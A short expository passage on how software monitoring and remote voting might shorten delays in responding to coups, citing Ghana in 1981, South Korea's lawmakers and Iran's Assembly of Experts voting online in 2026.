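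Earlier detection is probably the easiest improvement, since software can monitor networks and troop movements around the clock. But a warning is useful only if someone acts on it, as Ghana's president failed to do in 1981. The same monitoring could help a president identify officers who might resist him.

Some delays come from rules that computing can't change. South Korea's lawmakers lost most of their time gathering in one room. A remote vote could have saved much of it, but only if the law had allowed one and the network had stayed up. Iran's Assembly of Experts voted online in March 2026, but the objection that members had to vote in person delayed the choice of a leader by five days.
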